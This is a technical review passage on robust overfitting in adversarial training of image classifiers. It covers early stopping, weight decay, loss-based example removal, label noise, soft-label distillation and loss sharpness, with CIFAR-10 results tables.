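Rice and colleagues found that making a network larger and training it for longer have opposite effects on robust test error, although both allow the network to fit more complicated patterns. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with 28-layer Wide ResNets, the final checkpoint had higher robust test error than the best one at every width, but the widest networks had the lowest errors at both checkpoints. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 lowered the best checkpoint's error by 1.4 points.

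The final error followed a double-descent curve as width increased, with the second descent starting at a width factor of about 5. Unlike in standard training, this was well before any network could classify all its training data correctly, in this case the attacked training images. Double descent over model size and robust overfitting during training therefore occur together.

Rice and colleagues show that width and training time have different effects, but don't establish why. One plausible explanation builds on Belkin and colleagues' account of double descent. A wider network can represent more functions that fit the training data equally well, including smoother ones, which training tends to find. Longer training leaves the set of functions unchanged and moves the network towards ones that fit the training images more closely. In adversarial training, this means fitting details that don't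 carry over to new images.

Extra width also lowers the error much less than training for too long raises it. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights in a convolutional network, but it lowered the final error by only 2.6 points. The much smaller ResNet-18 had an error of 46.7% at its best checkpoint, lower than the widest network's 48.8% at the end of training.

### Weight penalties and altered images

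The classical remedy for overfitting is to add a penalty on large weights to the loss. An ℓ2 penalty, or weight decay, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and an ℓ1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values. The ℓ1 penalty tends to bring small weights to zero because it pulls all weights towards zero equally hard, whereas the ℓ2 penalty pulls each weight in proportion to its size.

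Other remedies alter the training images. Cutout blanks out a random square patch of each image, so the network cannot rely on any one detail. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, such as 70% cat and 30% dog.

Rice and colleagues tried several strengths of each remedy on the ResNet-18. The table gives the results for each remedy at its best strength, in percent. For early stopping, "final" means the checkpoint they chose using held-out images.

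| Method | Best robust error | Final robust error | Final standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7 | 46.9 | 18.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 | 15.9 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 or 51.4 | 15.7 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 23.3 |

The paper gives the final error with the ℓ2 penalty as 55.2% in the main text and one table, but as 51.4% in another table. The gap of 8.8 points in that second table fits 55.2%. However, 51.4% would fit the paper's description of ℓ2 as the best explicit penalty, since 55.2% is worse than the ℓ1 result. With either value, the ℓ2 penalty did much worse than early stopping.

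Neither the ℓ1 nor the ℓ2 penalty prevented robust overfitting without making the network underfit. The two weakest ℓ1 penalties left clear robust overfitting. The two strongest removed it, but only because the network could no longer fit its training images, so the training and test curves coincided at a high error. Strong ℓ2 penalties had the same effect. The usual recipe already includes a small ℓ2 penalty (weight decay) of 0.0005, so all the CIFAR-10 examples of robust overfitting above occurred despite it.

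Cutout worked best with patches 14 pixels wide, which cover up to 19% of a CIFAR-10 image. Larger patches reduced the rise in robust error, but it occurred at every size tested. Mixup came closer to preventing it. Its robust error was noisy but tended downwards throughout training, and the 2.8-point gap between its final and lowest values may be entirely noise. The standard deviation over the last five epochs was 1.3 points, and fluctuations of that size over 200 epochs would typically put the minimum about 3.6 points below the average. The drawback was that mixup's robust error settled at 49.1%, and its error on unperturbed images was about five points higher than with early stopping.

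Combining these remedies with early stopping didn't help much either. The best checkpoints with ℓ2, cutout and mixup had errors between 46.3% and 46.7%, compared with 46.7% without them. The only clear improvement on early stopping came from adding unlabelled images.

### A later test of weight decay

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, found the same tradeoff on a 28-layer Wide ResNet. Small weight decay penalties led to robust overfitting, and large ones kept the network from fitting its training data. Even at the best fixed strength, 0.00089, the loss on attacked held-out images rose late in training.

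They proposed changing the strength at every step. If g is the gradient of the classification loss and w the vector of weights, their method sets the strength to

$$\lambda_t = c\,\frac{\|g_t\|}{\|w_t\|}$$

Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero by λw, and λ is adjusted during training so that the length of this term is always c times that of the loss gradient. The CIFAR-10 experiments used c = 0.022, which keeps the pull at 2.2% of the gradient's length. With a fixed λ, this percentage changes during training, and the loss gradient can become so large that the penalty has little effect.

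On CIFAR-10, adaptive weight decay raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.2% to 50.0% and accuracy on unaltered images from 84.3% to 87.1%. Ghiasi and colleagues used held-out images to select the checkpoints for both networks, so the gain is in addition to any from early stopping. This seems to contradict the 2020 finding that penalties add almost nothing to early stopping.

The baseline was weak, though. Wang and colleagues reached 47.5% under AutoAttack with plain PGD training and early stopping on a ResNet-18, a much smaller network, and 51.9% on a 34-layer Wide ResNet. Ghiasi and colleagues held back 10% of the training images, compared with Wang and colleagues' 2%, and used a cosine schedule and a seven-step attack. These choices may explain part of the shortfall. Adaptive weight decay clearly improved their recipe, by almost five points, but it would probably add less to a stronger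 one.

### Early stopping and the ranking of methods

Early stopping requires only a small change to the usual procedure. In the experiment with 1,000 held-out images described above, Rice and colleagues measured robust error on those images during training and kept the checkpoint with the lowest error. Its robust error on the test set was within 0.2 points of the best checkpoint's. The best checkpoint often comes one epoch after the first learning-rate cut.

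A held-out sample of 1,000 images is enough to choose a checkpoint, even though it gives a fairly imprecise estimate of robust error. At an error rate of 47%, the standard deviation from sampling is about 1.6 points, so the sample can't reliably separate two neighbouring checkpoints with nearly equal errors, but choosing the wrong one raises robust error very little. The sample only has to be large enough to distinguish the checkpoint with the lowest robust error from the end of training, where a ResNet-18's error is typically six or more points higher.

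This simple procedure changed how PGD adversarial training compared with newer methods. TRADES had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers generally saw as a substantial advance on PGD training. Under the same 20-step attack, Rice and colleagues' early-stopped PGD network had an error of 42.3%. With their own, slightly stronger attack, the comparison depends entirely on the choice of checkpoint:

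| Checkpoints compared | PGD training | TRADES | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD final, TRADES best | 51.4 | 45.0 | TRADES, by 6.4 points |
| Both best | 43.2 | 45.0 | PGD, by 1.8 points |
| Both final | 51.4 | 50.6 | TRADES, by 0.8 points |

Most of TRADES's apparent advantage therefore came from comparing its early checkpoint with a PGD network that had trained for too long. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains from almost all recent improvements to PGD training. An outside test, Croce and Hein's AutoAttack comparison, supported this conclusion. In April 2020, Rice and colleagues reported that their early-stopped network ranked fifth in that comparison, and first among defences that used no extra data.

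Later results under AutoAttack slightly favour TRADES. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the best ResNet-18 checkpoint reached 48.1% accuracy with TRADES and 47.5% with PGD training. On a Wide ResNet, the figures were 52.8% and 51.9%. These differences are small, so the two methods are still roughly level, as Rice and colleagues had claimed.

Early stopping avoids the rise in robust error but doesn't explain it. It also ends training while the network could still learn to resist more attacks on its training images. At every width Rice and colleagues tested, robust training error was higher at the best checkpoint than at the final one. Stopping early usually means lower accuracy on unaltered images as well. In Wang and colleagues' PGD run on a ResNet-18, this accuracy was 81.6% at the best checkpoint and 84.7% at the end.

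No one knows in advance when to stop training. Xiao and colleagues derive an optimal stopping time for a simplified model of training, but it depends on the unknown distance between the initial weights and the best possible ones. They suggest using a validation set instead.

### How recent papers choose checkpoints

The 200-epoch schedule from 2020 is still in use, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the standard schedule for robust overfitting. Selecting a checkpoint by its robust accuracy is also common, but papers differ in how much they report. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tests the network after every epoch against the attacks used in training and evaluates the best epoch. This is a reasonable way to choose a network to use, but the best result alone doesn't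 show how much robustness the network would have lost with further training.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) introduces BETA, a form of adversarial training in which the attack and the training have different objectives. It gives results for both the last checkpoint and the one that did best on held-out data. BETA performs about as well as the older methods at the best checkpoint and much better at the last, because its robust accuracy doesn't fall late in training. Comparing only the last checkpoints would make BETA look like a large advance in robustness, but its main advantage is that it doesn't need early stopping.

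The choice of checkpoint can even reverse a ranking. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared three optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual choice in adversarial training. AdamW scales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients, and Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it is about equally strong in all directions. They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 for 100 epochs at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with these robust accuracies in percent:

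| Optimizer | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 45.8 | 41.7 | 4.1 |
| AdamW | 39.6 | 38.6 | 1.0 |
| Muon | 43.9 | 43.7 | 0.2 |

SGD leads by two points at the best checkpoint but trails Muon by two points at the last. Yan and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using a small validation subset and acknowledge that this may bias the results. Muon's small drop doesn't mean that it prevents robust overfitting in general. When they trained against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, Muon's accuracy on images facing either attack fell from 39.3% to 37.8%, while SGD's fell from 40.4% to 35.1%.

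## Experiments on the training examples and their labels

The learning rate affects when robust test error starts to rise. To find out which training images the network is fitting at that point, several groups have removed, reweighted or relabelled training examples. One group blames examples with a small loss and another blames hard examples, but they measured difficulty at different times and may be describing the same images.

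### Removing examples by their loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ perturbation radii from 0 to 10/255 and recorded the loss on the attacked training images. Robust overfitting occurred only at large radii, where the training images were a mixture of small-loss and large-loss ones. At small radii, most of the images had a small loss. Either group in the mixture could have caused the overfitting, so the researchers then removed each in turn at a radius of 8/255.

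Removing large-loss images from about epoch 100 onward, just before overfitting usually starts, did not prevent a substantial fall in robust test accuracy. Removing small-loss images throughout training eliminated the fall. The results were the same on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with an ℓ2 attack, and with a Wide ResNet.

Some of the small-loss images already had a small loss before the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, while others reached a small loss only after the cut. Yu and colleagues call the first group original small-loss data and the second group transformed small-loss data. They removed each group separately and found that the transformed images caused most of the overfitting.

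They suggest that the network becomes more robust during training, so an attack of fixed radius becomes too weak on some images, and that training on these weakly attacked images does harm. This doesn't fit well with their own result that training on the original small-loss images did little damage, because the attack is also weak on those images.

Minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT) keeps every image but raises the loss of those below a threshold, which is 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 4.0 on CIFAR-100. A cross-entropy loss of 1.5 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of e^−1.5, or about 22%. "Small-loss" images therefore include many that are far from easy, including some that the network misclassifies. On CIFAR-100 the threshold corresponds to a probability of 1.8%, barely above the 1% from guessing evenly among the classes.

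MLCAT has two versions. Loss scaling multiplies the loss of each small-loss image by the factor that brings it up to the threshold, so an image with a loss of 0.15 has ten times its usual influence on the weights. Weight perturbation temporarily moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the small-loss images, then computes the training gradient at those weights. The table gives robust accuracies in percent for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

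| Method | 20-step PGD, best | 20-step PGD, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.3 | 44.4 | 48.0 | 42.1 |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.9 | 56.9 | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.5 | 57.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 |

Loss scaling appears to remove robust overfitting completely under PGD, but AutoAttack shows that the network was never very robust. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of scaled losses against attacks that rescale the network's output scores. The flat PGD curve is therefore poor evidence about the cause of robust overfitting. Loss scaling also does nearly the opposite of removing small-loss images, since it increases their influence.

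Weight perturbation makes the network more robust. However, Yu and colleagues also tested an earlier method that perturbs the weights to raise the loss on all images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.9% at the best checkpoint and 49.7% at the last. Targeting small-loss images added less than a percentage point and did not make the drop between checkpoints any smaller.

### Training on easy and hard examples

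Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to hard training examples. They averaged each image's loss under attack over all training epochs, then scored the image by the share of training images with a higher average loss, counting ties as half. Scores are therefore near 0 for the hardest images and near 1 for the easiest. They report that the scores hardly depend on the network's architecture or the length of training. The hardest images include ambiguous and wrongly labelled ones, and the easiest images in each class look very similar to one another.

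They then trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on only 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with equal numbers from each class. Robust overfitting occurred with 10,000 random images but not with the 10,000 easiest. With the 10,000 hardest, training failed to produce a robust network and overfitting was more severe. The result with random images shows that a smaller training set doesn't by itself prevent robust overfitting. But the easiest images are also less varied, so either their easiness or their lack of variety could explain why robust overfitting didn't occur with them.

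Liu and colleagues also trained on the full dataset and tracked the loss in ten groups of images, from hardest to easiest. The loss fell fastest on the easiest images early in training, and on the hard ones late in training, when robust test error was rising. This timing suggests that fitting the hard images may contribute to robust overfitting, but it would look similar if those images were harmless, because once the loss on easy images is close to zero, only the loss on harder ones can fall much further.

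Reweighting gives more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues used a fast form of adversarial training that reuses each image's previous attack. They weighted each image by the probability the network gave its correct class under attack, so hard images counted for less. This raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a 34-layer Wide ResNet from 44.5% to 46.2%. Accuracy rose much more, to 51.2%, when they mixed a running average of the network's own predictions into each one-hot label.

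However, when Liu and colleagues started with the easiest images and added progressively harder ones, the harder images improved the network as long as training stopped early.

### Whether both findings can hold

Yu and colleagues sort images by their current loss, while Liu and colleagues use their average loss over all of training. Suppose an image has a loss of 2.5 for the first 100 epochs and 0.4 for the next 100. Its average loss is 1.45, which may place it among the harder images, but after epoch 100 its current loss is far below the MLCAT threshold of 1.5. An easy image whose loss falls from 0.3 to 0.1 is below the threshold throughout.

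The hard image in this example is what Yu and colleagues call transformed small-loss data, the kind they found most responsible for robust overfitting. The two findings are therefore compatible if the damage occurs when the network fits hard images after the learning-rate cut. Lin and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to over-memorization, in which the network becomes too confident on particular images. This explanation is similar because high confidence in the correct class means a small loss.

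Removing large-loss images at epoch 100 didn't help, which is harder to explain because many of these images must be hard. Perhaps the removal left moderately hard images in the training set, and the network went on to fit those. Liu and colleagues excluded the moderately hard images too by training on only the easiest fifth. Images whose loss stays large until the end may also matter little, because the network never fits them. Neither group tested this directly by removing images that rank as hard on average, but only once their current loss becomes small.

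### The limits of removal experiments

Removing images also makes the training set smaller, which tends to increase overfitting. Removing small-loss images eliminated overfitting despite this effect, which makes that result more impressive. The result for large-loss images is harder to interpret, because the smaller training set could have offset any benefit from removing them.

Removing training images changes the model's weights, which also changes the attacks on the remaining images, even if the attack radius and number of steps stay fixed. An improvement could come from these changed attacks rather than from the absence of the removed images.

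A further difficulty is that removing small-loss images limits how closely the network can fit any image. Yu and colleagues describe removal as a special case of MLCAT in which images with a loss below the threshold contribute nothing to the training loss. An image drops out when its loss falls below the threshold and returns if its loss rises above it again. This stops the network from reducing the loss on any image much below the threshold, so it could prevent robust overfitting regardless of which images cause it.

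This scheme also divides the total loss by the full batch size. If 96 of the 128 images in a batch fall below the threshold, the other 32 have a quarter of the influence they would have in a batch of their own. The effect is similar to lowering the learning rate for those images while keeping weight decay at full strength. A fairer comparison would drop the same number of random images from each batch.

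### Memorized labels

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network can memorize attacked images with random labels. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. With true labels, both PGD training and TRADES reached almost 100% accuracy on attacked training images. With random labels, TRADES still reached almost 100%, but PGD training failed to converge.

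TRADES and PGD training used the same network, so it had enough capacity to memorize the random labels. Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute PGD training's failure to unstable gradients. A small change in the weights also changes the attack, so the gradient for an image can shift abruptly from one update to the next. TRADES avoids this at first because its clean loss dominates early training, and the network memorizes the unaltered images before the attacked ones. PGD training also memorized the random labels when it began with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the loss on attacked images.

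They argue that robust overfitting comes from memorizing one-hot labels, which give all the probability to one class. If an image lies close to the boundary between two classes, the network should be unsure about its attacked version, but training on the one-hot label pushes it toward complete certainty. As evidence, they report that robust overfitting doesn't occur at small radii, where attacked images stay close to the originals, and that the same images are hard for different networks.

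To measure this agreement, they trained two networks from different random starts and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. The Kendall rank correlation between the rankings was 0.85. Ignoring ties, this means the networks agreed on which image had the higher loss in about 92% of pairs. Difficulty is therefore mostly a stable property of the images, as Liu and colleagues also found. But a consistently hard image can still have a suitable label, so the agreement is only weak evidence for the explanation. The absence of overfitting at small radii is also weak evidence, because most other explanations predict it.

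Their remedy is temporal ensembling, which penalizes predictions that differ from the network's past predictions. For each image, the program keeps a running average p of the network's predictions on the unaltered version and updates it every epoch:

$$p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,p_i + 0.1\,f_\theta(x_i)$$

The training loss on the attacked image then becomes

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big) + w\,\big\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i) - \hat p_i\big\|_2^2$$

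where p̂ is the average rescaled to sum to 1, and w is a weight that increases to 30 during training. Ten epochs after the learning-rate cut, predictions from before the cut still make up about 35% of the average (0.9 to the tenth power). If the network suddenly becomes much more confident about an image, the penalty therefore rises.

Dong, Xu and colleagues compared this with other ways of handling unreliable labels. Label smoothing moves a little probability from the correct class to the others, by the same amount for every image. Self-adaptive training mixes the network's past predictions into the labels. Co-teaching trains two networks, and each selects images with a small loss for the other to train on, because the labels of those images are more likely to be right. The table gives AutoAttack accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent.

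| Method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.7 | 41.8 | 5.9 |
| With label smoothing | 49.0 | 44.4 | 4.6 |
| With Co-teaching | 49.6 | 48.5 | 1.1 |
| With self-adaptive training | 50.2 | 49.7 | 0.5 |
| With temporal ensembling | 50.6 | 49.6 | 1.0 |

Label smoothing, which softens every label equally, left most of the drop in robust test accuracy in place. Temporal ensembling and self-adaptive training adjust the target separately for each image, and they almost eliminated the drop. This fits the idea that one-hot labels are much less suitable for some images than for others. However, both methods also slow down changes in the network's predictions, which could reduce overfitting even if every label were suitable.

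Temporal ensembling also reduced the drop on SVHN, from 8.4 points to 0.8. On CIFAR-10, it lowered final accuracy on unaltered images from 84.8% to 82.8%.

Co-teaching discards large-loss images and reduced the drop to 1.1 points. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Yu and colleagues, who removed large-loss images and still saw substantial overfitting. The methods differ in when they remove images and in which network chooses them, and either difference could affect the result. The claim that large-loss images play no part in robust overfitting at least needs more testing.

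### Resistance to wrong labels

Adversarial training fits some labels less readily than others. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) inspected the training errors of adversarially trained networks by hand and found several wrongly labelled images in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Both PGD training and TRADES failed to fit at least some of these images, as well as some unusual but correctly labelled ones.

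Dong, Xu and colleagues reported near-perfect training accuracy using a large network and no explicit regularization, so their result may not conflict with this one. Adversarial training seems to delay the memorization of unusual and wrongly labelled images rather than prevent it. That fits the finding that the loss on hard images falls last.

Sanyal and colleagues also explain why memorizing a wrong label can harm robust accuracy much more than standard accuracy. Suppose a network memorizes a cat photograph with the label "dog", creating a small "dog" region among the cats. The network then misclassifies an unmodified cat image only if the image falls inside that region, but it makes a robust error on every cat image that an attacker can move into the region. They prove that under certain conditions on the data, any classifier that perfectly fits a noisy training set has high robust error,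 even if its standard error is low.

Robust overfitting shows the same contrast, since on CIFAR-10 robust error rises while standard error falls slightly. But the explanation can't apply literally to memorized CIFAR-10 images. Two different photographs almost always differ by more than eight levels in some colour value, so an attacker with a radius of 8/255 can't turn one into the other. Memorizing a wrong label would have to change the network's decisions over a much larger region.

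### Label noise created by the attack

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that attacks make some labels wrong even if every original label was right. Suppose everyone would label each of 100 photographs "cat". An attack makes the photographs slightly ambiguous, so that the true probabilities for each become 90% cat and 10% dog. If someone relabelled the attacked images using these probabilities, about 90 would be labelled "cat" and 10 "dog". But adversarial training keeps the label "cat" for all 100, so about 10% of the labels are effectively wrong.

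The best prediction for such an image is 90% cat. The assigned label is always "cat", so the training loss at that prediction is 0.11, while the expected loss under the true probabilities is 0.33. If the network raises its prediction to 99%, the training loss falls to 0.01 but the expected loss rises to 0.47. Training therefore pushes the network toward overconfidence. The predicted class is still "cat", so this alone doesn't increase the number of errors. For robust error to rise, the excess confidence must also distort the network's decisions on other images.

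Dong, Liu and Shang derive a lower bound on the share of wrong labels:

$$\text{label noise} \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; \text{a sampling term}$$

Here q is the average true probability of the assigned label on the original images. L limits how fast the true probabilities can change as the image changes, and σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of the probability of the assigned label within the radius. The sampling term shrinks as the training set grows. For small radii, the bound increases with the radius and with the ambiguity of the original images. This fits the finding that robust overfitting is worse at larger radii.

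The bound gives only the minimum amount of noise, so it doesn't prove that the actual noise follows the same pattern. If every original image is completely unambiguous, q is 1 and the bound gives no information, although noise can still occur, as in the cat example.

An experiment that kept the adversarial examples fixed, instead of regenerating them during training, gives stronger evidence. Dong, Liu and Shang attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on the attacked images in the ordinary way. Test error showed clear overfitting when the attack radius was 16/255, but not when the images were left unattacked. Random Gaussian noise didn't cause overfitting either, even at a radius of 80/255.

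Overfitting can therefore occur without a new attack at every step, and altering the images isn't enough to cause it. The alteration has to move the image towards another class, which Gaussian noise doesn't do. These results don't prove that the labels are wrong. An attacked image of a cat that people would confidently call a cat could contain faint patterns that the network associates with dogs, and training on it could teach the network misleading patterns.

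Nobody can directly observe the true class probabilities of an attacked image. Dong, Liu and Shang approximate them with the predictions of an adversarially trained network. They prove that these predictions are close to the true probabilities under certain conditions, but acknowledge the approximation may be inaccurate. At a radius of 8/255, people usually see little difference between the original and the attacked image, so the 10% in the cat example may be too high for most photographs.

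### Double descent over training time

Nakkiran and colleagues had found that wrong labels can make test error fall, rise and fall again during ordinary training. If attacks create label noise, adversarial training should show the same pattern, and robust overfitting would be the rise in the middle. Dong, Liu and Shang tested this by training 28-layer Wide ResNets for much longer than usual, at a constant learning rate of 0.1. In a network with a width factor of 5, robust test error rose and then fell again at around 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it rose without a second fall, and in a small one it fell throughout.

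In 2020, Rice and colleagues took the opposite effects of width and training time as evidence that double descent doesn't explain robust overfitting. But their runs lasted only 200 epochs, so they couldn't have seen a second fall in robust test error that takes about 1,000 epochs. Their results are still evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which width and training time both just make the model more complex. Their widest network was well into the second descent over width, so if that version were right, further training should have helped it rather than harmed it.

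Wang and colleagues also used a constant learning rate of 0.1, but found that the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 stayed roughly level for 1,000 epochs. The results most likely differ because Dong, Liu and Shang used no weight decay. In a network with normalization layers, multiplying a layer's weights by a constant often leaves the network's output unchanged, so a step of a given size has less effect when the weights are large. Without weight decay the weights can keep growing, which has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

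Waiting for the second fall in robust test error isn't a practical remedy, at least with the usual training recipe. Dong, Liu and Shang saw the fall with cosine and cyclic schedules extended to 1,000 epochs, but not with the piecewise schedule. They suggest that the very small learning rate late in the piecewise schedule delays it. Someone who sees robust test error rise at epoch 100 would have to train for several times longer than usual, and the error might still not fall below its earlier minimum.

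### Soft labels from an earlier network

If one-hot labels are unsuitable for attacked images, better labels should prevent robust overfitting. Dong, Liu and Shang obtain them by self-distillation, in which a network learns from the predictions of another network with the same architecture. They first train a teacher adversarially, then train a student on soft labels that combine the teacher's prediction with the original label:

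$$\text{soft label} = \lambda\, f_{\text{teacher}}(x+\delta;\,T) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{one-hot label}$$

The temperature T divides the teacher's output scores before they become probabilities, and a value above 1 makes the prediction less confident. The ratio λ sets how much of the label comes from the teacher. Suppose the classes are cat and dog, and the teacher gives an attacked image of a cat an 80% probability of being a cat. A temperature of 1.47 lowers this to 72%. With λ at 0.8, the soft label's probability for cat is then 0.8 × 72% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 78%, which leaves 22% for dog.

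Earlier work on distillation used a temperature of 2 and a ratio of 0.5. Dong, Liu and Shang instead chose the values that gave the lowest loss on attacked held-out images. On CIFAR-10, these were a temperature of 1.47 and a ratio of 0.8. The table gives the AutoAttack accuracies, in percent, of a pre-activation ResNet-18 at its best and last checkpoints. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

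| Dataset | One-hot labels, best / last | Fixed soft labels, best / last | Tuned soft labels, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.4 / 41.4 | 48.8 / 46.3 | 49.1 / 48.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8 / 19.8 | 25.8 / 23.6 | 26.4 / 26.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.2 / 15.4 | 17.9 / 17.2 | 18.3 / 18.4 |

The fixed soft labels more than halved the drop in robust accuracy, and the tuned ones nearly eliminated it. The tuned labels also improved the best checkpoint by between one and two points, so they help even when training is stopped early. They worked with TRADES and FGSM training too. With FGSM, accuracy at the last checkpoint rose from 35.4% to 43.8%. The main drawback is having to train a teacher first, which roughly doubles the computation.

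These results support the label-noise explanation but don't prove it, because soft labels also keep the student from lowering its training loss by becoming almost certain about every training image. MLCAT and temporal ensembling also discourage such certainty, and they reduce robust overfitting by a similar amount. The benefit may therefore come from limiting confidence, whether or not the soft labels are closer to the true class probabilities. Other groups have combined distillation with weight averaging, which makes the effect of the labels harder to isolate.

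### Teachers that make overfitting worse

Whether soft labels help depends on the teacher. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, studied students that learn from a robust teacher's predictions while training on attacked images. The student's robust overfitting was mild when the teacher was the best checkpoint of an earlier run of the same network, and worse when the teacher was the last checkpoint. Larger teachers gave inconsistent results, and even a highly robust one could produce a student that overfitted badly.

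Lee and Chung attribute the difference to images that the student can't learn to classify robustly. To find these images, they trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods and ten random starts per method. They collected the training images that all 60 misclassified at their best checkpoints. There were 5,217 such images for ResNet-18, about a tenth of the training set. There were 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones, and 1,559 for a 34-layer Wide ResNet.

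At least 3,658 of the images that no ResNet-18 learned could therefore be learned by at least one of the Wide ResNets. Most of these images can't simply be mislabeled. Whether an image is learnable depends partly on the network, even if the order of difficulty is similar across networks.

The teacher's confidence on these images determines whether the student has to memorize them. In a two-class problem, a student that can't detect the pattern identifying a particular image gives each class a probability of 50%. If the teacher also gives each class 50%, the student already matches the soft label. If the teacher detects the pattern and gives one class 99%, the student can match that label only by memorizing accidental details of the image. Lee and Chung argue that these details gradually outweigh the robust patterns the student has learned. A more robust teacher can therefore be worse for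 a small student, because it is confident about images whose patterns the student can't detect.

Lee and Chung report that a teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images, measured by the entropy of its predictions, is a strong indicator of how robust its student will be, which gives a practical way to choose a teacher. Measuring the entropy takes little computation, but identifying the images as they did requires 60 trained networks for each student architecture.

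The number of unlearnable images doesn't predict how much a network overfits without a teacher. With PGD training alone, all ten ResNet-18 networks failed to learn 8,360 images, while all ten 34-layer Wide ResNets failed to learn 2,608. Yet in experiments by Yu and colleagues, both kinds of network lost about six points of AutoAttack accuracy after the best checkpoint of PGD training. Unlearnable images could still be the cause, because Lee and Chung argue that even a small share of them can produce robust overfitting. But if so, something other than their number must determine how far robust accuracy falls.

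## Measurements of how sharp the loss is around the trained weights

After the best checkpoint, the loss on attacked images (the robust loss) becomes sharper around the weights, meaning that small changes to the weights raise it more than they did before. Methods that keep this loss flat usually reduce robust overfitting, and some improve the best checkpoint too. But most of them also stop the network from fitting its training images closely, and this, rather than the flatness, may be why they help.

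Flatness could matter because the best weights for the training images differ slightly from the best weights for test images. Suppose the loss along one direction is (a/2)d², where a is the curvature and d is the distance from the minimum. If the training and test minima are 0.1 apart, using the training minimum adds 0.01 to the test loss at a curvature of 2 and 1.0 at a curvature of 200.

### How to measure flatness

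Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, move the weights w by a small random amount ν, attack the test images again using the changed weights, and record how much the robust loss rises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_{w+\nu}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big] - \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_{w}(x+\delta),\,y\big), \qquad \|\nu^{(l)}\|_2 \le \xi\,\|w^{(l)}\|_2 \text{ for each layer } l$$

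Here ξ limits the size of the change in each layer relative to the size of that layer's weights. Stutz and colleagues call this measure average-case flatness, but "sharpness" is clearer because a larger value means a sharper loss. Worst-case sharpness uses the most harmful change to the weights instead of averaging over random changes. PGD finds that change by adjusting the weights and the images together.

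Measuring sharpness accurately requires a new attack after each change of weights. An attack designed for the original weights is weaker against the changed ones, so reusing it makes the loss look flatter than it is. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, argue that two earlier studies failed to connect sharpness with robustness because they reused attacks in this way.

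Stutz and colleagues averaged the rise in loss over ten random weight changes, each up to half the size of each layer's weights (ξ = 0.5). For the worst case, they searched a radius more than 600 times smaller (ξ = 0.00075). After ordinary PGD adversarial training, the loss rose by 1.21 in the average case and 6.48 in the worst case. The loss therefore climbs very steeply in a few directions that random changes almost never hit.

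### Why the change must scale with the weights

Suppose a network has one hidden unit and outputs v · max(0, ux). With u = v = 1 and an input of 1, the output is 1. Changing the weights to u = 10 and v = 0.1 leaves the output unchanged for every input. But adding 0.1 to v raises the output to 2 in the rescaled network, compared with 1.1 in the original. The rescaled network would therefore be much sharper by an unscaled measure, although both networks are the same function. If the change is instead 10% of v, the output rises to 1.1 in both.

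The same problem affects the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Researchers often measure sharpness by its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. In the example, with a squared loss of ½(output − 1)², rescaling multiplies the curvature along v by 100. Stutz and colleagues rescaled a trained network without affecting its robustness. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue fell from 1990 to 505 when they scaled the weights up and rose to 7936 when they scaled them down. Across their networks, they found no correlation between this eigenvalue and robustness.

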